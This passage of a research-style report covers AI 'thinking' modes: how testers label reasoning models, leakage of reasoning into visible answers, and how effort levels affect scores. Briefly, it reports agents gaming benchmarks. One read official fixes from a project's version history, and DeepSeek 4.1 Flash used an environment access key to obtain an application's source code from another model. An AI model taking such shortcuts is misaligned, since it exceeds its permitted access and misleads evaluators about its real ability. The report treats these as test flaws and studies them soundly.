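| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | On | Effort level and switch | Yes, up to high effort |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | On | Effort level and "between_tools" | Before the reply only, up to high effort |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | Effort level and switch | Yes |
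| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | On | Effort level | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | On (medium) | Effort level | Yes, with "none" |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | On (medium) | Low, medium, high | No |
| Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash | On (medium) | Minimal, low, medium, high | Nearly, with "minimal" |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | Budget of 0 to 24,576 tokens | Yes, with a budget of 0 |
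| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | Budget of 512 to 24,576 tokens, or 0 | Yes |
| Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B | On (xhigh) | Low, medium, xhigh and switch | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | On | Low, high, max and switch | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | On | Effort level | No |

### How testers turn settings into labels

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes some of the most widely used labels. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* defines terms such as token, provider and open weights, and explains how the company measures thinking time, but has no entry for "reasoning model". Its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) briefly defines reasoning models as those that "think" before answering. The company's page on Claude Opus 5 classifies it as a reasoning model because it uses extended thinking or chain of thought. This criterion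 is closest to the behaviour test, although a developer can turn thinking off on Opus 5.

Artificial Analysis ranks each setting of a model as a separate entry. On 5 December 2026, the top four entries in its *Comparison of Models* were Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort, Fable 5.2 at xhigh, GPT-6.2 Astra at max, and Fable 5.2 at high. The list also contains GPT-6 Luna at low effort and "GPT-6 Luna (non-reasoning)", which is the same model with thinking off. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a "High" entry and a "Non-reasoning" one.

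In these lists, "non-reasoning" can mean either that the tester turned thinking off, as with GPT-6 Luna, or that the model never had it. Claude 3 Sonnet has the label although it came out before Anthropic offered thinking, and its Artificial Analysis page includes a misleading note that a reasoning variant may also exist. Some entries leave out the setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accepts four thinking levels and defaults to "minimal", but it is listed under its plain name, so a reader can't tell from the name how much it was allowed to think.

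Artificial Analysis compares non-reasoning models only with each other, but compares reasoning models with both kinds, according to its page for the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.5. A middling model can therefore look strong if it is labeled non-reasoning and weak if it is labeled reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the label also determines some of the test settings, including how much a model may write.

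Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels models both by category and by effort level. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, it divides models into a reasoning series and a non-reasoning series. In its data tables, it adds the effort level to the model's name, as in "GPT-5 mini (high)", which it states it tested at high effort. The effort level is redundant in "GPT-5 Pro (high)", because Microsoft's reference page lists high as the only level that model supports.

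### A category or a matter of degree?

Epoch AI's two series provide one argument for a yes-or-no label. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Pooling the two groups would hide a large change in the rate of progress. But training models to think probably explains only part of the gap. As developers moved their best data and most of their effort to models with a thinking mode, the non-reasoning series would have received fewer strong new entries.

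A yes-or-no label also matches a practical boundary in the software. OpenAI does not let developers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, at any effort level other than "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call tools through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface only at "none", and DeepSeek V3.1 can call tools on Together AI only with thinking off. Going from "none" to "low" can therefore break a program, while going from "low" to "medium" changes only the speed and cost. The label also helps buyers, such as someone building a voice assistant who needs to know whether users may have to wait through a trace before hearing anything.

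A yes-or-no label for reasoning can hide most of the variation in results. Willison describes an Artificial Analysis chart on which DeepSeek V4 Flash, at max effort, scores about 50 and costs roughly $0.03 per task. "Kimi K3 (low)" is among the models that cost ten times as much and score about the same or lower, while "Kimi K3", with no level in its name, scores higher. All three runs had thinking on, so the label puts them in the same class, even though Kimi K3's rank relative to the DeepSeek model depends on its effort level.

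The label does not even predict speed reliably. Artificial Analysis estimates time per task by dividing a model's output tokens by its output speed. GPT-6 Luna at low effort is the fastest entry on the list, at about 0.5 minutes. With thinking off, the same model ranks fourth, and because the second-place entry takes 1.5 minutes, it must take at least three times as long as it does at low effort. With thinking off, it must have written more tokens per task, produced them more slowly, or both. Many of the tasks involve long sequences of actions, and a model that plans a little may need fewer actions, though the timings alone cannot confirm this.

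Treating reasoning as a matter of degree requires a way to measure it. Counting thinking tokens is better than relying on the names of effort levels, but it is still imperfect. Models use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, so the same text can produce different counts. Artificial Analysis therefore converts its speed measurements to a common unit based on an older OpenAI tokenizer. When it has no average thinking-token count for a model, it assumes 2,000. A larger count doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning either, because some models are wordier or check the same step repeatedly.

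Much of the dispute comes from using one word for both a model and a particular run of that model. Whether training taught a model to write a trace is close to a yes-or-no question, and the answer does not depend on the settings. The amount of thinking during a test can vary from question to question, and it can be zero even for a reasoning model. Artificial Analysis already labels runs by listing each setting separately. If models and runs are labeled separately, GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model, but a score from its default setting is a direct-answer score.

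## Does switching thinking off give a model that does not reason?

A model usually still reasons with thinking switched off. The setting removes the separate trace, but the model can work through the problem in its visible reply, which researchers call leakage. A score labelled "non-thinking" can therefore come from replies that contain thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Working-out in the visible answer

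*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the hybrid model Qwen3-8B, in both modes, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. It tested them on AIME24 (the 2024 school mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). It also counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which suggest that a model is reconsidering its work.

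| | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24: accuracy | 63.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| AIME24: tokens per answer | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| AIME24: reflection words in all answers | 12,184 | 184 | 0 |
| MATH500: accuracy | 92.8% | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| MATH500: tokens per answer | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| MATH500: reflection words in all answers | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |
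| GPQA: accuracy | 59.1% | 47.9% | 30.2% |
| GPQA: tokens per answer | 7,451 | 1,365 | 775 |
| GPQA: reflection words in all answers | 66,152 | 616 | 0 |

Switching thinking off cut AIME24 answers to about a third of their length, but they were still more than twice as long as the older model's. On one geometry problem with thinking off, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty, wrote out numbered steps, interrupted them with "Wait", and finished with the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it reached the correct answer, 113.

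The word counts are totals across all answers, so the number per answer is much smaller. The accuracy figures are consistent with ten attempts at each problem, which would make 300 answers on AIME24. On that basis, Qwen3-8B used about 0.6 reflection words per answer with thinking off and about 41 with thinking on. On MATH500 with thinking off, it used about one reflection word for every eight answers, so most answers contained none.

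An answer can contain reasoning without using any of these words, so Wang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, sort the answers into three categories. These were no reasoning, explicit reasoning (inside the thinking block) and implicit reasoning (an empty thinking block, but reasoning or reflection in the visible text). Across three sizes of Qwen3 and all three benchmarks, GPT-OSS-20B classified 92 to 100% of the non-thinking answers as implicit reasoning.

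*Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same percentages as shares of only those answers that the word count had already flagged, which would make them much less striking. That description cannot be right for the 98% reported for Qwen3-8B on AIME24. The answers in that run contained only 24 reflection words, so the word count could have flagged at most 24 answers, and no share of 24 or fewer answers rounds to 98%.

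It is less clear what the judge counted as reasoning. As a control, the judge also checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found no reasoning on any of the three benchmarks, although that model wrote 1,729 tokens per AIME24 problem and almost certainly showed some steps. The prompt in the published geometry example also includes an instruction to reason step by step, so some of the visible working may be there because the user asked for it.

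The accuracy gap between the two models does not measure leakage either, because Qwen3-8B belongs to a newer generation with different training and would probably have scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct even with equally short answers. The paper also reports different scores for the older model elsewhere, with 13.3% on AIME24 and about 75% on MATH500.

### Three models from one starting point

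To avoid comparing different model generations, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. They used only thinking examples for the first, only direct answers for the second, and about five thinking examples to every four direct answers for the third, the hybrid.

With thinking on, the hybrid scored 86.1% on MATH500, close to the 86.7% scored by the version trained only to think. Training on thinking examples also changed what the hybrid did with thinking off. It scored 77.4% and wrote 2,971 tokens per answer, including about 13 reflection words, while the version trained only on direct answers scored 53.1%, wrote 430 tokens per answer and used no reflection words.

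Much, but perhaps not all, of the 24-point difference in accuracy probably comes from the extra visible working. The thinking examples could have taught the hybrid model some mathematics that also helps with short answers, and it was trained on only about 36,000 direct examples. The paper's AIME24 results can't settle this, because one table lists the hybrid's accuracy with thinking off as 5.0% and another lists it as 23.3%.

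The same paper identifies four training choices that reduce leakage. The table shows their effect on the direct mode of a hybrid built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again on MATH500.

| Change in training | Tokens per direct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for the two modes (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
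| Two direct examples per thinking example, instead of about one (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking examples first, then a mixture (20,000 examples) | 2,214 → 870 | 60.1% → 47.3% |

The last change follows the order Qwen used for Qwen3. Wang and colleagues suggest that long thinking examples dominate training when the two kinds are mixed from the start, which leaves the model less able to learn the short style. They did not test this explanation. The change also lowered accuracy by nearly 13 points with 20,000 examples, although the drop almost disappeared with 140,000.

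Their final recipe combines the larger dataset with the two-stage order. Compared with ordinary mixed training on 80,000 examples, it cut the length of direct answers on MATH500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. But the hybrid's direct mode was less accurate than the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 75.4% with 641 tokens.

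On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the recipe cut direct answers from 2,014 to 957 tokens, but accuracy also fell, from 81.0 to 60.6%. Accuracy on those questions had apparently depended heavily on the leaked working.

### Separating the modes inside the network

*Path-Lock Expert* tries to reduce leakage by changing the network. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. The new design gives each layer two feed-forward parts, one for each mode. The last mode flag in the prompt selects which one the model uses for the entire reply. The modes share everything else, so the model needs about 1.67 times the storage of an ordinary one but no more computation per token.

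Wang and colleagues built this model from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and compared it with an ordinary hybrid trained on the same 54,000 examples. With thinking off, the new design shortened AIME24 answers from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens and reduced reflection words from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer. Accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. With thinking on, both models scored about 60%. The shared feed-forward parts therefore seem to cause some of the leakage, although the new model's answers are still too long to call direct.

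Another of their experiments suggests that those tokens improve accuracy. The direct training examples came from a larger Qwen model with thinking off. The researchers removed examples that contained reflection words, but the remaining answers could still include reasoning steps. They then trained another version of the model on examples that a stronger model had condensed into short answers without reasoning. Accuracy with thinking off fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME24 and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH500.

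The researchers ran this test to rule out imitation of the larger model's style as the source of their gains. The result also suggests that the direct mode needed visible steps to solve competition problems. Filtering out "wait" and "hmm" removes signs of second thoughts but can leave those steps in place.

A model marketed as direct-answer can do the same. Qwen released Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a non-thinking model, yet it wrote 9,932 tokens per answer on AIME24 and scored 63.3%. In one run with thinking on, the hybrid Qwen3-4B used 11,596 tokens and scored 61.7%. Adding a no-thinking flag to the Instruct model's prompt only shortened its answers to 7,950 tokens and lowered its score to 56.7%.

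Long visible working may also help explain the high direct-answer scores in the first section's table. This can't be confirmed from the scores alone, because they come without answer lengths.

### Twenty-five models answer image questions

Leakage is not limited to small Qwen models or to text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested 25 model configurations in both modes on PatternEval, a set of 2,415 questions about images. Of these, 1,181 test visual perception, 579 involve charts or text in images, and 655 require knowledge and reasoning. Another model, Seed-2.0-Pro, checked each visible answer for four kinds of failure:

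- **Leakage:** the answer contains draft analysis, self-correction or narration of the model's own process. A polished explanation for the user does not count.
- **Repetition:** the answer restates the same content without need.
- **Contradiction:** the answer makes two incompatible claims and leaves both standing.
- **Performative reasoning:** the answer looks like an analysis but gives no real support for its conclusion.

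The failure rate was higher with thinking off in all 25 configurations, and by more than 20 percentage points in 17 of them. The table shows the percentage of answers with any failure, and the percentage with leakage, for seven of the models.

| Model | Any failure, thinking on | Any failure, thinking off | Leakage, thinking on | Leakage, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.0 | 49.6 | 0.1 | 47.4 |
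| GPT-5 Nano | 12.5 | 35.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 33.2 | 1.5 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4.2 | 29.3 | 3.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 18.9 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 3.1 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Leakage accounts for most of the failures in most models, but GPT-5 Nano leaked little. Its main problem with thinking off was performative reasoning, which appeared in 28.2% of its answers. GPT-5.5 hardly leaked at all, so a hybrid model can have a direct mode that doesn't show its working. GPT-5.5 also lost 15.7 points of accuracy with thinking off, more than any other configuration. Kimi-K2.6 lost 6.7 points, and may have lost less because it moved some of its working into the answer.

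The failure rate depended heavily on the type of question. With thinking off, Kimi-K2.6 failed on 87.8% of general reasoning questions but on only 3.2% of questions about recognising what an image shows, which require little working that could leak.

These percentages do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions to provoke failures. They looked for failures in sample answers, especially difficult ones written with thinking off, and then collected more questions of the same kinds. This probably exaggerates both the failure rates and the gap between the modes.

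The test also ignores any separate trace. A model that corrects itself three times passes if the corrections appear only in its trace, but fails if they appear in the visible answer. The gap therefore partly reflects where a model puts its working. Ignoring the trace is reasonable for a test of what users see, but the gap does not mean that the models reasoned more with thinking off.

The judge was more reliable on leakage than on some other failures. The researchers compared five candidate judges with human labels on 2,500 answers, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a judge misses failures or raises false alarms. The judges scored 90 to 95 on leakage, but only 56 to 63 on contradiction and 42 to 65 on performative reasoning, so GPT-5 Nano's high rate of performative reasoning is less certain than Kimi-K2.6's high rate of leakage. The judge, Seed-2.0-Pro, was also one of the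 models tested, so its own low failure rate needs confirmation from another judge.

### How rewarding correct answers can increase leakage

If the thinking block is closed and writing out reasoning steps makes a correct answer more likely, reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer will favour replies with those steps in the visible text.

Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained the direct-answer model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Rewarding only correct answers raised its leakage rate on PatternEval from 23.4% to 31.5% and its accuracy by just over one point. They then repeated the training and deducted up to a tenth of the reward for the four kinds of failure. Leakage fell to 17.2%, with accuracy about the same as before. On a separate set of ten benchmarks, the penalty lowered this model's accuracy by 0.7 points and the smaller 4B model's by 1.9 points.

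The effect can be larger on mathematics. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning only with thinking off. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems, also with thinking off, rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13.0 per answer. Before this training, the model scored 74% with thinking on.

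The researchers tested whether the model had learned new ways to solve problems or was reusing what it already did in thinking mode. They call the second possibility "thinking leakage", which is distinct from visible working-out, although the two occurred together here. They found a small part of the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) that distinguishes the two modes. While the trained model was answering, they replaced that part with the original model's values, which removed 75% of the gain in accuracy.

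They also exaggerated the change that training had made to the weights. The resulting model came close to the accuracy of thinking mode but never exceeded it. At the strongest setting, about half of its replies contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although no block was open.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar conclusion with three models and three training methods, tested only on competition mathematics. In nine trained versions that had improved with thinking off, reversing the shift towards thinking mode removed 42 to 79% of the gain. They measured that shift along a single direction in the activations, so the rest of the gain is not necessarily a new ability.

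These results make improvements in non-thinking scores harder to interpret. If a new version of a model scores higher with thinking off, it may have become better at answering directly, or it may just be doing more of its usual thinking in the answer. Comparing the length of its answers before and after training would give a first indication of which is happening.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

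In Qwen3, the thinking-off prompt differs from the thinking-on prompt only by the four tokens of an empty thinking block. Transformers read earlier tokens through many components called attention heads, and in Qwen3-8B a few of these heads attend strongly to the empty block. When Zhu and colleagues blocked the 5% of heads that attend to it most from reading it, the model's next-token predictions moved 72% of the way towards those of thinking mode. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads moved them only 3% of the way.

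Liu and Honavar pushed models in the same direction without any training. They left thinking off and added the average difference between the two modes' activations to the model's activations as it wrote. This recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost by turning thinking off, and reflection words became almost as frequent as in thinking mode. The models had therefore kept their ability to reason when thinking was turned off.

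A non-thinking score therefore measures a model that was told not to use a separate reasoning trace. How much the model still reasons depends on its training, the question and the prompt. The leakage rates of 47.4% for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.3% for GPT-5.5 suggest that two models with thinking off may be doing quite different things.

Even an answer with no visible steps can depend on several steps of computation, like the bare "15%" for the sales chart in the first section. Extra tokens can help with this computation even when they are unrelated to the problem. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) builds on work by Greenblatt, which reported that earlier large language models gained nothing from meaningless filler but that more recent ones do. Adding 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

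Word counts and judges that read the answer cannot detect this kind of computation. They can show that a model wrote out its reasoning, but a short, clean answer does not show that the model did not reason. The experiments on activations measure how closely a model's internal state resembles its own thinking mode. A model could work out "15%" in several internal steps without resembling that mode.

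## How much does thinking change scores on text tasks?

Thinking can raise a model's score on a text task by almost 90 points, leave it unchanged, or lower it a little. The effect depends on the task, the model, and how much reasoning the model already writes out with thinking off.

### One teacher, two kinds of answer

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) removed most of the training differences that usually separate reasoning models from direct-answer models. They had one hybrid model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same prompts with thinking on and with thinking off. They then trained small student models from the older Qwen2.5 family, in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other. One training set had 1.3 million general prompts and another had 300,000 mathematics prompts. Three other models judged each final answer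 by majority vote and ignored the working.

The table gives average scores for students trained on the general prompts. Each cell lists the score after training on direct answers, then the score after training on reasoned answers.

| Student size | General, open-ended | General, multiple choice | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24.9 → 41.3 | 49.6 → 43.5 | 17.7 → 22.4 | 28.6 → 29.9 |
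| 1.5B | 37.0 → 60.5 | 65.2 → 65.0 | 24.1 → 43.7 | 41.2 → 56.1 |
| 3B | 52.2 → 64.7 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 60.3 → 70.9 |
| 7B | 56.4 → 70.4 | 79.1 → 84.2 | 45.0 → 66.3 | 63.9 → 85.7 |
| 14B | 66.1 → 74.2 | 82.3 → 90.4 | 53.6 → 74.7 | 76.2 → 90.9 |

Reasoning helped in 18 of these 20 cases. The two exceptions were the smallest students on general multiple-choice questions, which test common sense and everyday knowledge. On open-ended mathematics, the 3B reasoning student scored higher than the 14B direct-answer student, 55.4 to 53.6.

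When students trained on the mathematics prompts, reasoning still helped with mathematics from 1.5B upwards, but it damaged the small students' general abilities. The 0.5B student scored 31.8 on general open-ended tasks after direct training and 8.2 after reasoning training. The 14B student scored only 1.6 points lower after reasoning training. The direct-answer students trained on the same mathematics prompts without this damage, so the reasoning format must have caused it.

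Boizard and colleagues conclude that answer format predicts better than subject whether reasoning is worth the extra compute, and that it is worth it on open-ended tasks but not on multiple-choice ones. In mathematics, reasoning raised the 7B student's accuracy by similar amounts on both formats, 21.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 21.3 on open-ended ones. But reasoning students wrote about 10 to 15 times as much as direct-answer students on multiple-choice questions, compared with about 7 times as much on open-ended ones. For the same compute, a larger direct-answer student usually did at least as well as a reasoning student, except on open-ended tasks with students of 7B or more.

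Traces were 1.5 to 2 times as long for wrong answers as for correct ones, probably in part because harder questions produce both long traces and mistakes. Cutting long traces short saved computation but reduced accuracy correspondingly.

The study probably understates how much working through a problem helps in mathematics, because its direct answers also include some working. In one published example, the teacher's direct answer to a question about a limit goes through numbered steps and is 1,417 characters long, while its reasoned answer is 11,225 characters long. On problems like this one, the students learned to give either short or long working, never just the final answer.

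### What o1's reasoning was worth in training compute

Point gains are hard to compare across benchmarks because five points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. In 2025, Epoch AI tried to express the gain in a common unit by asking how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score.

It first fitted an S-shaped curve *f* to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models, as a function of the compute that went into their initial training. It then found the compute *C*\* at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided by the compute used for GPT-4o:

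compute-equivalent gain = *C*\* / *C*(GPT-4o), where *f*(*C*\*) = o1's score.

An ordinary GPT model would have needed roughly nine times GPT-4o's training compute to match the reasoning model on the GPQA Diamond science questions. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training added less than 20% to training compute.

A similar calculation for Anthropic's models gave a central estimate of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with thinking off, and turning thinking on roughly doubled the gain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially its predecessor plus reasoning training, which Epoch AI considers plausible but cannot confirm, about half of the gain from that training remains with thinking off.

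Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain because it had few data points, some of the benchmark questions may have been in the training data, and it had to guess which models to pair. The figure of nine compares the first reasoning model with the direct-answer model OpenAI sold before it, so it can't be applied to the two modes of a current hybrid.

### Eight current models, one effort level at a time

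The best evidence for current models comes from *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models at several effort levels with the same questions and prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts for six of those models on AIME 2026 (30 problems, ten attempts each) and GPQA Diamond (198 questions, four attempts each). "Top" is the highest level tested. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, this was xhigh, because max would have cost too much.

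| Model | AIME: off | AIME: low | AIME: top | GPQA: off | GPQA: low | GPQA: top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 82.4 | 91.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 | 72.6 | 86.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 96.7 | 64.0 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 97.3 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 90.0 |
| Inkling | 25.7 | 77.7 | 94.3 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 87.9 |
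| GLM-5.2 | 46.0 | – | 90.7 | 66.7 | – | 91.9 |

For the three GPT-5.6 models, most of the gain comes from raising thinking from off to low. Above low, the scores flatten as they approach 100%. The gains are smaller on GPQA, where a model can guess among the options and some questions depend more on knowing a fact than on reasoning.

With thinking off, the AIME scores range from 7.3% to 79.7%. At the highest effort level, they range from 90.7% to 99.7%. The size of the gain therefore depends mostly on how well each model scores with thinking off. Terra gains 90 points and Sonnet 5 gains 18, but their scores at the highest level are within a point of each other. Sonnet 5 scores higher with thinking off than at low effort. This may be because it writes its working into the visible answer when it has no separate trace, as several models in the previous section did, but keeps everything short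 at low effort. Sun and colleagues did not check for this.

The pattern is less regular on agentic tasks, in which a model acts repeatedly through tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 39.3% with thinking off to 70.8% at xhigh effort, while Inkling's fell from 42.7% with thinking off to 37.1% at max effort. An agent without a reasoning trace can partly compensate by trying a command, reading the result and trying again. On tasks that Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with thinking off cost 4.6 times as much. The extra calls probably also explain why Artificial Analysis found the later GPT-6 Luna slower with thinking off than at low effort.

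An average can also hide changes in which tasks a model solves. At the xhigh thinking level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high, and failed eight that it had solved at high. But each task ran only once at each level, and when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The Terminal-Bench reversals are therefore weak evidence that extra thinking makes particular answers worse.

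Some gains from higher effort come from looking up the answer instead of working it out. SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, and in the original test environment, a project's version history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, while its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59.1% at both levels. The original 16-point improvement therefore can't be taken as evidence of better programming, though 44 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain.

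### Palindromes and share prices

Thinking helps less on tasks that need little reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on operations with letters, such as counting the characters in a word or recognising a palindrome. It tested two models with thinking both on and off. One of them, Gemma4-31B, scored almost the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks, where its scores were close to the maximum.

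Thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at identifying palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four solved examples, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt included none. The drop came entirely from real palindromes, of which the model recognised 90.8% without thinking and 77.3% with it. The researchers suggest that this happens because the reasoning trace adds irrelevant variation to a nearly solved task.

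Language models have trouble with letters because a token usually covers several of them. With thinking off, accuracy in counting the letters of English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. With thinking on, it fell from 100% to 75%. The two results pool different sets of models, so the comparison isn't clean, but they suggest that thinking helps most when the letters are hardest to read off directly.

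In financial forecasting, a well-argued answer can still turn out wrong. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, had three models rank 100 American shares on 241 days in 2024 at different levels of reasoning effort. A simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked shares and bet against the ten lowest. Each model ranked the shares separately using numerical data, news, and news with company names removed. This gave nine comparisons between low effort and a baseline of no thinking (or "minimal" for Gemini), with nothing else changed.

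None of the nine showed a reliable benefit or ruled one out. The largest estimate was a gain of 6.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, for DeepSeek with numerical data. Its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 7.2 to a gain of 19.6. Over a year of 250 trading days, that range adds up to between a loss of 18 percentage points and a gain of 49.

One clearly negative result came when Chen and Wang repeated the experiment three times on 48 of the dates. On the news without names, low thinking effort lowered DeepSeek's result by 9.0 basis points a day, with an interval from −16.2 to −1.8. The same comparison over the full year gave a slightly positive estimate of 1.4, so the harm may be specific to those dates. DeepSeek's results also rose and fell across its four thinking levels rather than improving steadily with more thinking.

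The amount of thinking in this study also varied widely. GPT-5.6 Luna used 371,323 thinking tokens over 4,044 low-effort tasks, an average of at most 92 tokens to rank 25 shares. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 across its three thinking levels. The GPT result therefore provides almost no evidence on whether extended thinking helps models choose shares.

### Twenty software tickets at maximum effort

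Effort levels can differ just as much between companies. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026) asked agents to add 20 features to an existing web application. They ran each task three times at the model's default effort and three times at its highest, so each percentage below comes from 60 runs, and each cost is the total for those 60.

| Model | Effort levels | Success | Cost |
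|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium → max | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium → max | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Medium → max | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High → max | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High → max | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium → high | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 |

The highest setting made OpenAI's models use about three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per step. Claude Opus 5 used about 60% more and Gemini only 3% more, so Gemini's lower score has little to do with thinking. It solved 14 runs, down from 17, and the three it lost were on tickets it had previously solved only two times out of three.

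Fable 5.1 is a better example of thinking that doesn't improve results. Its median run went from 23 to 45 minutes, but it failed on the same tickets at the same checks. Those tickets may depend on a requirement that the model keeps missing, in which case working longer on the wrong plan would not help.

Because the task set is small, the changes of five to ten points for Gemini, Opus and Sol could be luck. If the runs were independent, the difference between two scores near 30% would have a standard error of about eight points. Astra's 18-point change is only about twice that. Luna's rise from 0 to 16 successes is too large to attribute to luck. At max, it took 90 steps per run instead of 19 and ran the application's tests five times as often, so it did more work overall as well as writing longer traces.

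DeepSeek 4.1 Flash is another example of how higher effort can expose a flaw in a test. It first scored 37% at maximum effort, but in 22 of its 60 runs it had used an access key from its environment to ask another model for the application's source code. After Kryukov and colleagues blocked this, it scored 17% at maximum effort and 12% at its default effort.

### Does thinking collapse on hard problems?

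The best-known argument that thinking has limits is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (June 2025, revised November 2025). The paper uses four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model must move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two sets of *n* checkers change places, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

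Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its direct-answer counterpart, V3. Each model made 25 attempts per puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked the moves. On the easiest puzzles, direct answers were at least as accurate and much shorter. On harder ones, thinking gave a clear advantage. On the hardest, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model, though the thinking models reached zero at a somewhat higher difficulty. Near that point, their reasoning traces also became shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that these models lack a general ability to plan and that thinking only raises the difficulty at which they fail.

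In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test design. The reply's clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so a score of zero on those versions is not evidence of the models' ability. This objection does not apply to the other three puzzles.

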